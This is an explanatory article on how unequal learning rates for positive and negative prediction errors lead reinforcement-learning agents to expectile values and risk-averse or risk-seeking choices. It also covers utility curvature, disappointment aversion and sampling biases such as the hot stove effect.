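# How asymmetric learning from gains and penalties shapes the risk attitudes of trained agents

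## What do prediction error, learning rate and risk attitude mean?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from rewards, without being shown the right action. The agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, tries an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and adjusts its estimate of what that action is worth. The prediction error is the reward minus the previous estimate, so it is positive when the reward is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate is the fraction of the prediction error that the agent adds to its estimate.

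Most textbook agents adjust their estimates by the same fraction of the prediction error after good and bad surprises. If an agent instead adjusts more after good surprises, its estimates of uncertain options drift upwards, and it may come to prefer a gamble to a sure thing with the same average. It may come to avoid the gamble if it adjusts more after bad surprises. This preference for or against gambles is called a risk attitude. Designers sometimes build one in on purpose, but it can also arise unintentionally from the arithmetic of the update.

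### The update rule

Take a slot machine that pays 40¢ on half of all pulls and nothing on the rest, so that its average payout is 20¢. Write V for the agent's estimate of the machine, r for the payout and α for the learning rate. After each pull the agent applies one rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose V starts at 20¢, α is 0.2, and four pulls pay 40¢, 0¢, 0¢ and 40¢.

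| Pull | Estimate before | Payout | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 40 | +20.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 0 | −24.0 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 0 | −19.2 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 40 | +24.6 | 20.3 |

The estimate ends close to where it began, but it fluctuated along the way, and with a fixed learning rate it will keep fluctuating however many pulls follow. It is a weighted average of past payouts that gives recent ones more weight. The latest payout has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and earlier ones progressively less. A learning rate of 1 would make the estimate equal to the last payout, and a rate of 0 would keep it from changing. A rate of 1/n, where n is the number of pulls so far, makes the estimate the plain average of all payouts so far.

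Many tasks put several steps between an action and its reward. Temporal-difference (TD) learning handles these by letting one estimate stand in for rewards still to come. Its prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards. Imagine a light that always comes on one step before the machine becomes available. The light itself pays nothing. With the machine's estimate at 20¢, γ at 0.9 and the light's estimate still at zero, the error when the machine appears is 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18, and a learning rate of 0.2 lifts the light's estimate to 3.6¢. Value thus spreads backwards from rewards to the events that precede them. So does any mistake in the machine's estimate, since the light learns from that estimate and never from the payouts themselves. Neuroscientists know the same quantity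 from the brain, where, on the standard account that Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, short bursts and dips of dopamine signal it.

### From estimates to choices

Estimates alone do nothing until some rule turns them into choices. The simplest is to take the option with the highest estimate every time. A common alternative in models of animal and human behaviour, which Mahajan and Seymour (2026) set out in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, is the softmax rule. For options A and B it reads

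P(A) = exp(V_A/T) / [exp(V_A/T) + exp(V_B/T)]

T is the temperature. A low temperature makes the agent pick the better-looking option almost always, and a high one makes its choices close to random. (Many papers use the inverse temperature β = 1/T, for which high and low swap places.)

After its third pull, the agent above estimates the machine's value at 15.4¢. If it is then offered a sure 20¢ instead, it takes the sure money 99 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 72 percent at 5, and about 52 percent at 50, even though its estimates are the same in all three cases. An observer who sees only choices could therefore mistake a noisy agent for one that is indifferent to risk, which makes it harder to infer values from behaviour.

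The formula uses only the difference between the two estimates, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. Doubling both estimates, however, has the same effect as halving the temperature.

### Two learning rates

An asymmetric learner has a separate rate for each sign of the prediction error, α+ for positive errors and α− for negative ones. The asymmetry ratio, τ, sums up the imbalance:

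τ = α+ / (α+ + α−)

A τ of 0.5 is even-handed, a higher value is optimistic and a lower one is pessimistic. If α+ is 0.1 and α− is 0.3, τ is 0.25, and the same four payouts move the estimate from 20¢ to 22¢, then 15.4¢, 10.8¢ and 13.7¢. If the two rates are swapped, τ is 0.75, and the estimate moves from 20¢ to 26¢, then 23.4¢, 21.1¢ and 26.7¢. After the same two wins and two blanks, the two agents' estimates of the machine's value differ by 13¢.

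The ratio does not measure how fast an agent learns. Rates of 0.01 and 0.03 also give a τ of 0.25, and an agent with those rates develops the same risk attitude but takes far longer to do so. Some researchers report a different index, (α+ − α−)/(α+ + α−), which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 2τ − 1, so a τ of 0.25 corresponds to −0.5.

Unequal learning rates distort an estimate only while prediction errors continue. A machine that always pays 20¢ produces errors at first if the agent starts from the wrong estimate, but these shrink towards zero and V settles at 20¢ for any nonzero learning rates. The 0¢/40¢ machine never stops producing errors. This is why Botvinick and colleagues say that a larger α− leads to pessimistic estimates only if the environment is unpredictable, though any degree of unpredictability is enough.

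### Penalties, bad surprises and loss aversion

Learning more from negative outcomes is different from being more sensitive to punishment. "Negative outcomes" here means negative surprises, which are any outcomes below the agent's current estimate, while a penalty is a negative reward, such as a fine of 10¢. If an agent expects 20¢ and receives 15¢, it gains money but has a negative surprise, so α− governs the update. If it expects to lose 10¢ and loses only 4¢, it pays a penalty but has a positive surprise, so α+ governs the update.

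The model in *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* explicitly separates the type of outcome from the sign of the prediction error. A punishment that fails to arrive produces a positive prediction error, and a reward that fails to arrive produces a negative one. Reward trials and punishment trials each have their own pair of learning rates. Adding penalties to a task therefore does not by itself make an agent pessimistic, because penalties change what the agent learns about, and the ratio of α+ to α− is set separately.

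Loss aversion, unlike asymmetric learning, is a way of valuing outcomes in which a loss weighs more than a gain of equal size. If losses count double, a coin flip for plus or minus 10¢ has an average value of (10 − 20)/2 = −5, so the agent refuses it even if its learning rates are equal. Loss aversion has no effect on the same agent's choices at the 0¢/40¢ machine, because no outcome there falls below zero. An agent with a larger α−, however, values both gambles below their averages. Adding a dollar to every outcome of the coin flip removes the losses, so the loss-averse agent no longer marks the gamble down. The asymmetric learner, once its estimate has caught up with the new level, faces the same prediction errors as before.

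That test assumes that the agent counts losses from zero. If it instead counts them from its own running estimate, every negative prediction error is a loss, and doubling the weight of losses in the update is the same as doubling α−. Loss aversion and asymmetric learning are then the same, so calling an agent loss-averse means little unless we know what it measures losses from.

### Why an optimistic estimate is not yet a risk attitude

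An estimate is optimistic if it is above the true average outcome and pessimistic if it is below. A risk attitude is a pattern in an agent's choices. Given a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average, a risk-averse agent tends to choose the sure outcome, a risk-seeking agent tends to choose the gamble, and a risk-neutral agent favors neither.

*Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* tested 62 people aged 8 to 27 on choices of this kind. In one pair of machines, one paid a sure 20 points and the other had an even chance of paying 0 or 40. Another pair offered a sure 40 or an even chance of 0 or 80. Participants learned the payouts by trying the machines. Both machines in each of these pairs pay the same on average, so a consistent preference for one doesn't show how well someone is playing. Other trials included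 one machine that could never pay less than the other, to check that participants had learned the payouts.

An agent's estimates can be far too high without making it lean towards or away from a gamble. If an agent correctly values a sure 20¢ and a gamble at 20¢ each, raising both estimates to 35¢ does not change how it chooses. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver made this point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) about Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action and updates towards the highest estimate in the next situation. The highest estimate tends to be one that has erred upwards, so the values inflate, but if they all inflated equally, the agent's preferences would not change. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the harm to inflation that differs between options, because a global shift affects neither exploration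 nor the choice of the best action.

In practice, the error in value estimates does differ between actions. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning network on Atari games, its value estimates were consistently higher than the returns it earned. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, scores fell as it set in. A version of the algorithm that reduced the overestimation scored much higher on several games. These results are evidence that uneven errors damaged play, but they don't show that the network had become risk-seeking, since an uneven error can favour a safe option as easily as a risky one.

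An agent can also know the average outcome of every option exactly and still avoid gambles, if its objective subtracts an amount for variability. Mahajan and Seymour describe a family of such objectives, in which the agent maximises its average return minus a weight times some measure of risk. A positive weight makes the agent risk-averse and a negative weight makes it risk-seeking, even when it has every average right.

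Asymmetric learning connects estimates to risk attitude because it inflates the estimate of a gamble but not of a sure option. If two gambles have the same spread, such as one paying 0¢ or 40¢ and another paying 10¢ or 50¢, an asymmetric learner misjudges both by the same amount and still ranks them correctly. The bias affects its choices only when the options differ in how surprising their payoffs are.

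### Utility curvature

Economists have an older explanation of risk aversion that involves no learning. A second 20¢ may be worth less to someone than the first. Economists call this subjective worth utility, and if each further unit of money adds less utility than the last, the curve of utility against money flattens.

Let utility be the square root of the payout in cents. A sure 20¢ is then worth 4.47 units. The gamble pays 0 or 40¢ with equal chance, so it is worth 0 or 6.32 units, which averages 3.16, and the agent prefers the sure money. A sure 10¢ is also worth 3.16 units, so the agent would take any sure amount above 10¢ over the gamble. By the same reasoning, an agent whose utility curve bends upwards is risk-seeking.

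An asymmetric learner with a τ of 0.25 and no curvature also settles on about 10¢ for this machine. The two agents would therefore make the same choice here for different reasons, so one gamble isn't enough to tell them apart. The curved agent values a sure 40¢ at less than twice a sure 20¢, while the asymmetric learner values it at exactly twice. Another difference is that curvature should affect choices even when someone only describes the odds, before the agent has learned anything from experience.

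Choice data often cannot show whether a risk attitude comes from two learning rates or from curved utility. *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* fitted both accounts to players' choices and found that they fit almost equally well, with median scores of 131.9 for two learning rates and 131.1 for curved utility (lower is better). The study also simulated players for whom the correct account was known. The comparison identified the right account for 65 percent of the simulated players with two learning rates and 76 percent of those with curved utility, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The two accounts were this hard to tell apart even with 183 trials per person.

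Predicting an agent's behaviour from its learning rates looks easier than inferring its learning rates from its behaviour. A larger α− should make an agent cautious and a larger α+ should make it bold, and *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* cites human evidence for both effects. But temperature, curvature, loss aversion and uneven inflation also affect the agent's choices, and few trained agents come with stated values of α+ and α−. How far can we predict which gambles an agent will take from how it learned, and what test would show that the prediction was wrong?

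## What value does an agent learn when good and bad surprises count unequally?

Suppose an agent with an α+ of 0.1 and an α− of 0.2 plays the machine that pays 0¢ or 40¢ with equal chance. If its estimate starts at the true average of 20¢, a win raises it by 2¢ and a blank lowers it by 4¢. Wins and blanks are equally common, so the estimate falls by 1¢ per pull on average. As it falls, wins become more surprising and blanks less so. At an estimate of 10¢, a win adds 3¢ and a blank removes only 2¢, so the estimate tends to climb again. It settles between 10¢ and 20¢, and this learned value determines which gambles the agent will accept.

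### The resting point

For any payout r, let (r − V)+ be the amount by which the payout exceeds the estimate, or zero if it falls short. Let (V − r)+ be the amount by which it falls short, or zero if it doesn't. With E[ ] for an average over all possible payouts, the estimate changes per pull by an average of

α+ · E[(r − V)+] − α− · E[(V − r)+]

and the drift stops where the two terms are equal:

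α+ · E[(r − V)+] = α− · E[(V − r)+]

Raising the learned value V shrinks the upward errors and enlarges the downward ones, so the weighted errors balance at only one value of V. That value is the mean payout when the learning rates are equal, and an expectile when errors in one direction get more weight. An agent with an asymmetry ratio of τ learns the τ-expectile of the payouts.

The econometricians Newey and Powell introduced expectiles in 1987 using an asymmetric form of least squares. The mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from the data. The τ-expectile minimises the same average when squared distances to data above it have weight τ and those to data below it have weight 1 − τ. Lee, Zummo and Wu (2026), in *Limit Theory for Online Expectile Estimation under Short and Long Range Dependence*, write the asymmetric update as a way of finding this minimum from a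 stream of data, where each new observation moves the estimate a small step in the direction that reduces the weighted squared distance between them.

For a machine that pays a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the balance condition becomes α+ · p(R − V) = α− · (1 − p)V, and solving for V gives

V = R · α+p / (α+p + α−(1 − p))

The agent above learns V = 40 × 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.1) = 13.3¢, while the true mean is 20¢. Swapping the two learning rates raises V to 26.7¢.

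The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. The agent values the machine as if someone had multiplied the odds of winning by α+/α−. With α− twice α+, an even chance (odds of 1 to 1) counts as odds of 1 to 2, or one chance in three. The same 40¢ prize at other probabilities gives these values:

| Chance of winning 40¢ | True average | Learned value, α− twice α+ | Learned value, α+ twice α− |
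|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0¢ | 2.1¢ | 7.3¢ |
| 50% | 20.0¢ | 13.3¢ | 26.7¢ |
| 90% | 36.0¢ | 32.7¢ | 37.9¢ |

The bias in cents is largest when the chance of winning is near the middle of the range, but the bias as a share of the true value is largest when the prize is rare. The pessimistic agent undervalues a one-in-ten chance by 47 percent and a nine-in-ten chance by 9 percent.

When a machine has more than two payouts, V is still a weighted average, but the weights depend on which payouts lie above V, so to find V by hand we guess where it lies and then check. For example, if a machine pays 0¢, 20¢ or 40¢ with equal chance, we can guess that V lies between 0¢ and 20¢. Only the 0¢ payout is then below V, so it counts double, and V = (2 × 0 + 20 + 40)/(2 + 1 + 1) = 15¢. This is between 0¢ and 20¢, so the guess was right.

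### Which choices change

For a gamble with an even chance of paying s more or s less than some amount m, the formula reduces to

V = m + (2τ − 1)s

The factor 2τ − 1 is the alternative index of asymmetry from the previous section, so that index gives the bias per unit of spread. The value learned for a sure outcome has no bias because the outcome has no spread.

Expectiles also rise by a given amount when every payout rises by that amount, and they double when every payout doubles (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026, *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*).

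The first of these rules also applies to losses, because a machine that takes 40¢ or nothing, with equal chance, is the old machine with 40¢ subtracted from every payout. The pessimistic agent values it at 13.3 − 40 = −26.7¢, against a true average of −20¢, so it would rather lose a sure 20¢ than play. It is exactly as cautious about losses as it is about gains. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) explains that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of human choice, instead describes people as typically risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. One fixed pair of learning rates cannot produce that reversal.

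An asymmetric learner's wealth doesn't affect how it values a gamble either. Suppose an agent's utility is instead the square root of its total wealth, and it already owns 1,000¢. It would accept about 19.9¢ in place of the 0¢/40¢ machine, close to the 20¢ average, because its utility curve is nearly straight over a 40¢ range. An asymmetric learner with the same wealth still values the machine at 13.3¢. Larger stakes don't change its attitude, so it values a 0¢/$40 machine at $13.33, which is also two thirds of the average.

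Asymmetric learning does not change every preference. If two machines offer the same 40¢ prize and differ only in the chance of winning it, both kinds of asymmetric learner rank the better chance higher, because V rises with p whatever the learning rates. An experiment built only from such machines would therefore show little sign of asymmetry in which option an agent prefers, though it could still show up in how consistently the agent chooses. The pessimistic agent's learned values differ by 2.9¢ between a 30 and a 40 percent chance, and by 6.1¢ between an 80 and a 90 percent chance, while the true difference is 4¢ in both pairs. Under the softmax rule at a temperature of 5, it would pick the better machine 64 percent of the time in the first pair and 77 percent in the second, while an even-handed learner would do so 69 percent of the time in both.

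The two agents can rank options differently when the prizes differ in size. A machine with a one-in-ten chance of paying 200¢ has the same 20¢ average as the 0¢/40¢ machine. The pessimistic agent values the 200¢ machine at 10.5¢ and prefers the 0¢/40¢ machine, while the optimistic agent values the 200¢ machine at 36.4¢ and prefers it.

### How bias compounds over several steps

So far each gamble has paid out at once. Now suppose the agent wins 100¢ if a coin lands heads twice in a row, a game worth 25¢ on average. There is no discounting, and α− is again twice α+. After the first head, the agent has an even chance of winning 100¢, which it values at one third of the prize, or 33.3¢. Before the first flip, it has an even chance of reaching that 33.3¢ position, so it values the whole game at one third of 33.3¢, which is 1/9 of the prize, or 11.1¢. If it had learned the game as a single gamble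 with a one-in-four chance of winning, it would value the game at 1/7 of the prize, or 14.3¢.

The difference is large enough to change a decision. Given a choice between the two-flip game and a sure 12.5¢, the agent that learned flip by flip takes the money, while the one that learned the game as a single gamble plays. If winning takes ten heads in a row, the flip-by-flip agent values the game at 1/59,049 of the prize and the single-gamble agent at 1/2,047, while the true expected value is 1/1,024. Optimism compounds in the same way. With the learning rates swapped, the two-flip game is worth 4/9 of the prize to the flip-by-flip agent and 2/5 to the single-gamble agent.

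The learned value depends on when the agent finds out how the coins landed. If a machine flips both coins out of sight and only then shows the result, the agent is not surprised after the first coin and learns a value of 1/7. A designer could make an agent more cautious just by showing it intermediate results, without changing any reward or learning rate. Extra steps that resolve no uncertainty don't have this effect.

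The two ways of valuing the game correspond to what Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, call static and dynamic risk. Risk is static if an agent applies its risk measure once, to the total return, and dynamic if it applies the measure again at every step. Q-learning with unequal rates learns the dynamic expectile. A practical advantage of the dynamic version is that the best action depends only on the agent's present situation. Under most static measures, it can also depend on what has happened so far, just as a gambler who is ahead may play differently from one who is behind. An agent can still target the static version by learning from whole episodes. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) uses a batch of complete episodes to estimate how the expectile of the total cost changes with the agent's policy. The mean squared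 error of that estimate shrinks at least as fast as one over the batch size.

Luo and Delage average over the agent's possible next actions before applying the asymmetric weights, so the agent's own random choices don't count as risk. They exclude these choices because a cautious agent that treated its own exploration as risky might explore too little.

Two learning rates are enough to learn the expectile but not other measures of risk, because only the expectile both meets finance's standard consistency requirements for risk measures and minimises an average error. Minimising an average error lets an agent learn the expectile from one outcome at a time. Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst few percent of outcomes, doesn't minimise an average error on its own, so Luo and Delage's agent keeps a second running estimate, of the threshold below which those outcomes lie.

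### Asymmetry as a control for caution

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), two engineers at Siemens, used this bias deliberately in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a trading agent whose caution an investor could set in advance. One existing method, penalising the variance of the total return, makes the best action depend on past rewards. Another, planning for the worst possible outcome, avoids that problem, but an investor who uses it never buys shares because their price can always fall. Neuneier and Mihatsch left the rewards unchanged and altered how the agent responds to prediction errors.

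Their algorithm is Q-learning with one extra parameter, κ, between −1 and 1. The agent computes the usual error δ, then multiplies it by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative. In the notation used here, α+ = α(1 − κ) and α− = α(1 + κ), so κ = 1 − 2τ. When κ is 0, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner. For the agent with α− twice α+, κ is 1/3. As κ approaches 1, the weight on positive errors approaches zero, and the policy approaches the one whose worst possible outcome is best.

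Neuneier and Mihatsch show that for any κ strictly between −1 and 1, there is exactly one set of values at which the weighted good and bad surprises cancel out on average. The algorithm converges to these values with probability one, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, if the agent stores a separate estimate for every combination of situation and action. They extend the guarantee to simple linear approximations only for problems about when to stop, and neither case covers deep neural networks. Learning also slows as κ approaches −1 or 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, their bound guarantees that each sweep through all the estimates removes at least 5 percent of the remaining error when κ is 0, but only 0.5 percent when κ is 0.9. A larger step size partly offsets this.

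Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the method on an artificial share whose price tends to rise, but which becomes more likely to crash the higher it goes. At each step the agent held either cash or shares, and it paid a fee to switch from cash to shares. At a κ of 0.3 the agent became more cautious about buying shares but treated shares it already owned as before. At 0.8 it also became more cautious about keeping shares it owned, and at 0.9 it chose to hold shares in only five of the possible situations. They then ran 10,000 simulations for each of three settings, from a starting point chosen because a crash was likely. Agents with a κ of 0.2 or 0.4 suffered fewer losses than the risk-neutral agent, and the upper end of their returns was not significantly different. The theory does not guarantee such a favourable result in general, and this one comes from a single artificial market and a single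 starting point.

In *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, Kose and Ruszczynski (2020) later proved similar guarantees for other risk measures. Their temporal difference (TD) methods, which apply a risk measure at each step, converge with probability one. They also tested the methods on a transportation problem.

### Curved responses to surprise

Unequal learning rates treat a surprise of 20¢ as exactly twice a surprise of 10¢, provided both have the same sign. Shen and colleagues dropped that restriction. Their agent passes the prediction error through a function u before learning from it:

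V ← V + α · u(δ)

The estimate then settles where the average of u(r − V) is zero, though Shen and colleagues' general version allows a level other than zero. If u consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, this is Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule. The agent is risk-averse if u becomes less steep as the error increases from negative to positive, and risk-seeking if u becomes steeper. Shen and colleagues proved convergence for any u whose slope stays between two positive limits. Exponential and power functions don't meet this condition, so they need small changes at very large errors or near zero.

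For every such u, the agent's risk attitude doesn't depend on its wealth, because the agent still measures outcomes from its own estimate. But its risk attitude can depend on the stakes. For example, if u(δ) = 1 − exp(−δ/20), with δ in cents, the agent values an even chance of 4¢ at 1.9¢, close to the average of 2¢, but it values an even chance of 40¢ at 11.3¢ and an even chance of 400¢ at only 13.9¢. Someone who tested this agent only with small gambles would find it nearly risk-neutral and miss its extreme caution about large ones.

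Curvature can also bring the agent closer to prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With two learning rates alone, a pessimistic agent underweights every chance of winning: it treats 10 percent as about 5 percent and 90 percent as about 82 percent. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the agent squares each error, keeps its sign and halves the result if it is positive. It treats a 10 percent chance of a prize as about 19 percent and a 90 percent chance as about 68 percent, without any separate rule for distorting probabilities.

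Shen and colleagues describe their framework as capturing different risk preferences for gains and losses, by which they mean positive and negative prediction errors. Subtracting 40¢ from every payout still lowers V by exactly 40¢, so an agent that prefers a sure 20¢ to the 0¢/40¢ machine must also prefer a sure loss of 20¢ to the machine that takes 40¢ or nothing. A designer could make the agent avoid risk on one machine and seek it on the other only by giving it a different u for each, which the framework allows.

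### Disappointment aversion

Economists had arrived at the same valuation by studying choice rather than learning. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, proposed that people judge each outcome of a gamble against the value of the gamble itself, and are elated by outcomes above that value and disappointed by those below it. The theory adds only one parameter, β, to standard expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. β sets how much more disappointing outcomes count than elating ones.

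Bellini and colleagues show that Gul's value is an expectile, the value at which the average elation is 1 + β times the average disappointment. This is the balance condition for an asymmetric learner with 1 + β = α−/α+, so the agent with α− twice α+ has a β of 1. If α+ is the larger rate, β is negative and the agent is elation-seeking. Gul's model uses utilities, so if an agent's rewards are a curved function of money, its risk attitude combines that curvature with the asymmetry.

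Gul wanted to account for the Allais paradox, a family of choices in which many people contradict expected utility theory. One version starts with a choice between a sure 30¢ and an 80 percent chance of 40¢. The agent with a β of 1 values the gamble at 26.7¢, so it takes the sure money. If both chances of winning are divided by four, the agent values a 25 percent chance of 30¢ at 4.3¢ and a 20 percent chance of 40¢ at 4.4¢, so it switches to the larger prize. An agent that maximises expected utility would not switch, because both expected utilities would also be divided by four and their order would stay the same. The asymmetric learner switches because its bias has no effect when an outcome is certain, so removing the certainty lowers the value of the 30¢ option more than it lowers the value of the gamble.

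The bend at zero also produces caution about very small gambles. For an even chance of gaining or losing s, the agent with a β of 1 subtracts s/3 from the average payoff, however small s is. A smoothly curved utility function subtracts an amount that shrinks roughly with the square of s, which is why the square-root agent with 1,000¢ in savings gave up only 0.1¢ on the 0¢/40¢ machine. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) observe that models like Gul's imply substantial aversion to any risk. Splitting a large gamble into smaller ones therefore does not make a trained agent's caution fade, whereas it would under smooth curvature.

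Bellini and colleagues add an interpretation that makes the caution look more deliberate. The pessimistic agent's value for a gamble is the lowest average that an imaginary opponent could inflict by picking any one event and multiplying its odds by 1 + β. At the 0¢/40¢ machine, the opponent would double the odds of a blank, lowering the average to 13.3¢. Unequal learning gives the agent a margin of safety against misjudged probabilities, but it also makes the agent undervalue gambles when the probabilities are exactly what they seem.

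### When the estimate actually gets there

The average drift is zero where the balance condition holds, but single payouts keep moving the estimate, so convergence has to be proved separately. Bellini and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the expectile with probability one if the payouts are bounded and drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and if the learning rates shrink appropriately over time. The rates must stay in a fixed ratio to each other, and their sum must be infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Rates proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of pulls, meet these requirements. Rates proportional to 1/n² shrink so fast that the estimate can stop short of the expectile.

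The proof tracks the squared distance between the estimate and the expectile. On average, the drift in each update reduces that distance by at least a fixed multiple of the learning rate times the distance, and the randomness of the payout adds at most a constant times the square of the learning rate. The squared learning rates have a finite sum, so the randomness can add only a limited amount over the whole of learning. If the distance settled above zero, the drift would remove an infinite amount in total, which is impossible, so the distance must go to zero. This proof covers one gamble that the agent learns about repeatedly. For sequences of decisions, Bellini and colleagues point to a 2022 result by Beggs, who proved convergence to a step-by-step valuation that includes Gul's as a special case.

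Many agents learn at a constant rate. The squares of a constant rate do not have a finite sum, so the agents' estimates keep fluctuating. Lee and colleagues found that the influence of the starting estimate shrinks geometrically, and that the estimate then hovers around the expectile at a typical distance proportional to the square root of the learning rate. At the 0¢/40¢ machine with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the estimate has a long-run average of 13.3¢ and a standard deviation of 5.1¢. Rates a tenth as large reduce the standard deviation to 1.5¢. After a few wins, an agent with the larger rates will regularly choose the machine over a sure 15¢, although its long-run value for the machine is lower. If payouts are correlated over very long stretches, lowering the learning rate reduces the fluctuations less than the square-root rule suggests.

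With constant learning rates, even the long-run average of the estimate may differ from the expectile unless the two rates are equal. The average does match the expectile at the 0¢/40¢ machine, because the estimate always stays between the two payouts, so a win is always a good surprise and a blank always a bad one. At the 0¢/20¢/40¢ machine, the estimate hovers around 15¢ but sometimes rises above 20¢, which turns the middle payout from a good surprise into a bad one. Lee and colleagues' bound on the resulting error shrinks as the learning rate falls and grows as τ approaches 0 or 1, so the expectile is a safer prediction for a slow, mildly asymmetric learner than for a fast, extreme one.

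All of these predictions assume that payouts keep arriving. Shen and colleagues' proof for agents that choose their own actions requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. Softmax choice meets this requirement under some technical conditions, because it gives every action a nonzero probability. An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate may abandon the machine after a few early blanks, and its estimate of the machine's value then stops changing.

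## Can an agent with equal learning rates still become cautious or reckless?

An agent with equal learning rates learns the true average of a gamble if it keeps seeing the payouts. But most agents see only the payouts of the options they choose, some learn from the highest of several noisy estimates, and all start from an initial guess. Any of these can produce a risk attitude even when α+ and α− are equal.

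### The hot stove effect

Suppose an agent can play the 0¢/40¢ machine or take a sure 18¢. It starts with correct estimates of both, uses a learning rate of 0.2 for every surprise, and always takes the option with the higher estimate. The machine's next four payouts will be 40¢, 0¢, 0¢ and 40¢, as in the first example.

| Round | Estimate of the machine | Choice | Payout | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
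| 1 | 20.0 | machine | 40 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 24.0 | machine | 0 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 19.2 | machine | 0 | 15.4 |
| 4 and after | 15.4 | sure 18¢ | 18 | 15.4 |

The machine's fourth payout would have raised the estimate to 20.3¢, but the agent has already left by then. Half of all such agents leave even sooner, because their first pull is a blank. A lucky start delays the exit but can't prevent it, because four blanks in a row bring the estimate below 18¢ from any level it can reach, and an agent that keeps playing will eventually get four in a row. Every one of these agents ends up with the sure 18¢, although the machine pays 2¢ more on average.

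An agent that overrates an option tries it again and discovers the error, but one that underrates an option avoids it, so the error goes uncorrected. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's cat, which jumped on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

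The agent need not abandon the gamble completely. Suppose it uses the softmax rule at a temperature of 5 and the alternative is a sure 20¢, equal to the machine's average payout. In the long run it picks the machine only 30 percent of the time. After any given pull its estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but a low estimate postpones the next pull, so the agent spends more time with low estimates than with high ones. A learning rate of 0.02 raises the share to 48 percent, and a temperature of 50 raises it to almost exactly half. Denrell and March likewise concluded, in general terms, that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias against risky and novel options. But the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

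*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that a bias appears whenever a better first impression leads to a larger sample, even for a learner that simply averages everything it has seen. Suppose an agent pulls the 0¢/40¢ machine twice, then pulls once more if both pulls were blanks and ten more times otherwise. On average, agents that began with two blanks end with an estimate of 6.7¢, those that began with two wins end with 23.3¢, and the rest end with 20¢. Weighted by how common each start is, the average estimate is 17.5¢, below the machine's true average of 20¢. The agent weights every payout equally, but its estimate is too low on average because ten further pulls dilute a good first impression more than a single pull dilutes a bad one.

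The proof uses one equation, in which the expected final average equals the true mean plus the covariance between the sum of the first-stage payouts and one divided by the total sample size. The covariance is negative if good first impressions lead to larger samples, positive if poor ones do, and zero if the learner fixes the sample size in advance.

In Denrell's main example, payouts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and one more if it isn't. The mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end below zero. With a standard deviation of 5, the mean final average is −0.705, so the bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation. This affects risk attitude because the learner underestimates riskier options more, while its estimate of a sure thing stays accurate.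 For a learner that takes plain averages, the bias fades as samples accumulate. Denrell proved that a single fixed learning rate also produces the bias.

The pattern persists even with ideal statistical reasoning. Denrell's Bayesian learners, who know how payouts vary and account for sample size, hold beliefs that are right on average. But in one simulation with noisy payouts, 57.7 percent of them believed that their option had a negative mean, although only half of the options had one. Learners with low beliefs had taken smaller samples and so stayed closer to their starting belief, which made low beliefs more common than high ones but less extreme.

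### When the gamble loses and when it wins

James March first connected this kind of learning to risk attitudes in his 1996 simulations. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) summarises his finding that a simple learner tends to become risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. One fixed pair of learning rates cannot produce this reversal, so finding it in an agent is some evidence that the agent's sampling is involved.

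Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) gives a formal theory in which a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff and a symmetric distribution, even if it follows an optimal learning policy. Sampling an option takes time and means forgoing other rewards, so giving up on one that started badly can be sensible. An observer who saw only the choices would still call the learner risk-averse.

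Whether a gamble's payoffs are symmetric matters. For example, a machine that pays 24¢ nine times in ten and takes 16¢ otherwise averages 20¢ per play. After five tries, an agent has a 59 percent chance of having seen only the 24¢ payoff, so the machine probably looks better than a sure 20¢. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* finds that risk-seeking can emerge for gambles like this, with frequent small gains and rare large losses.

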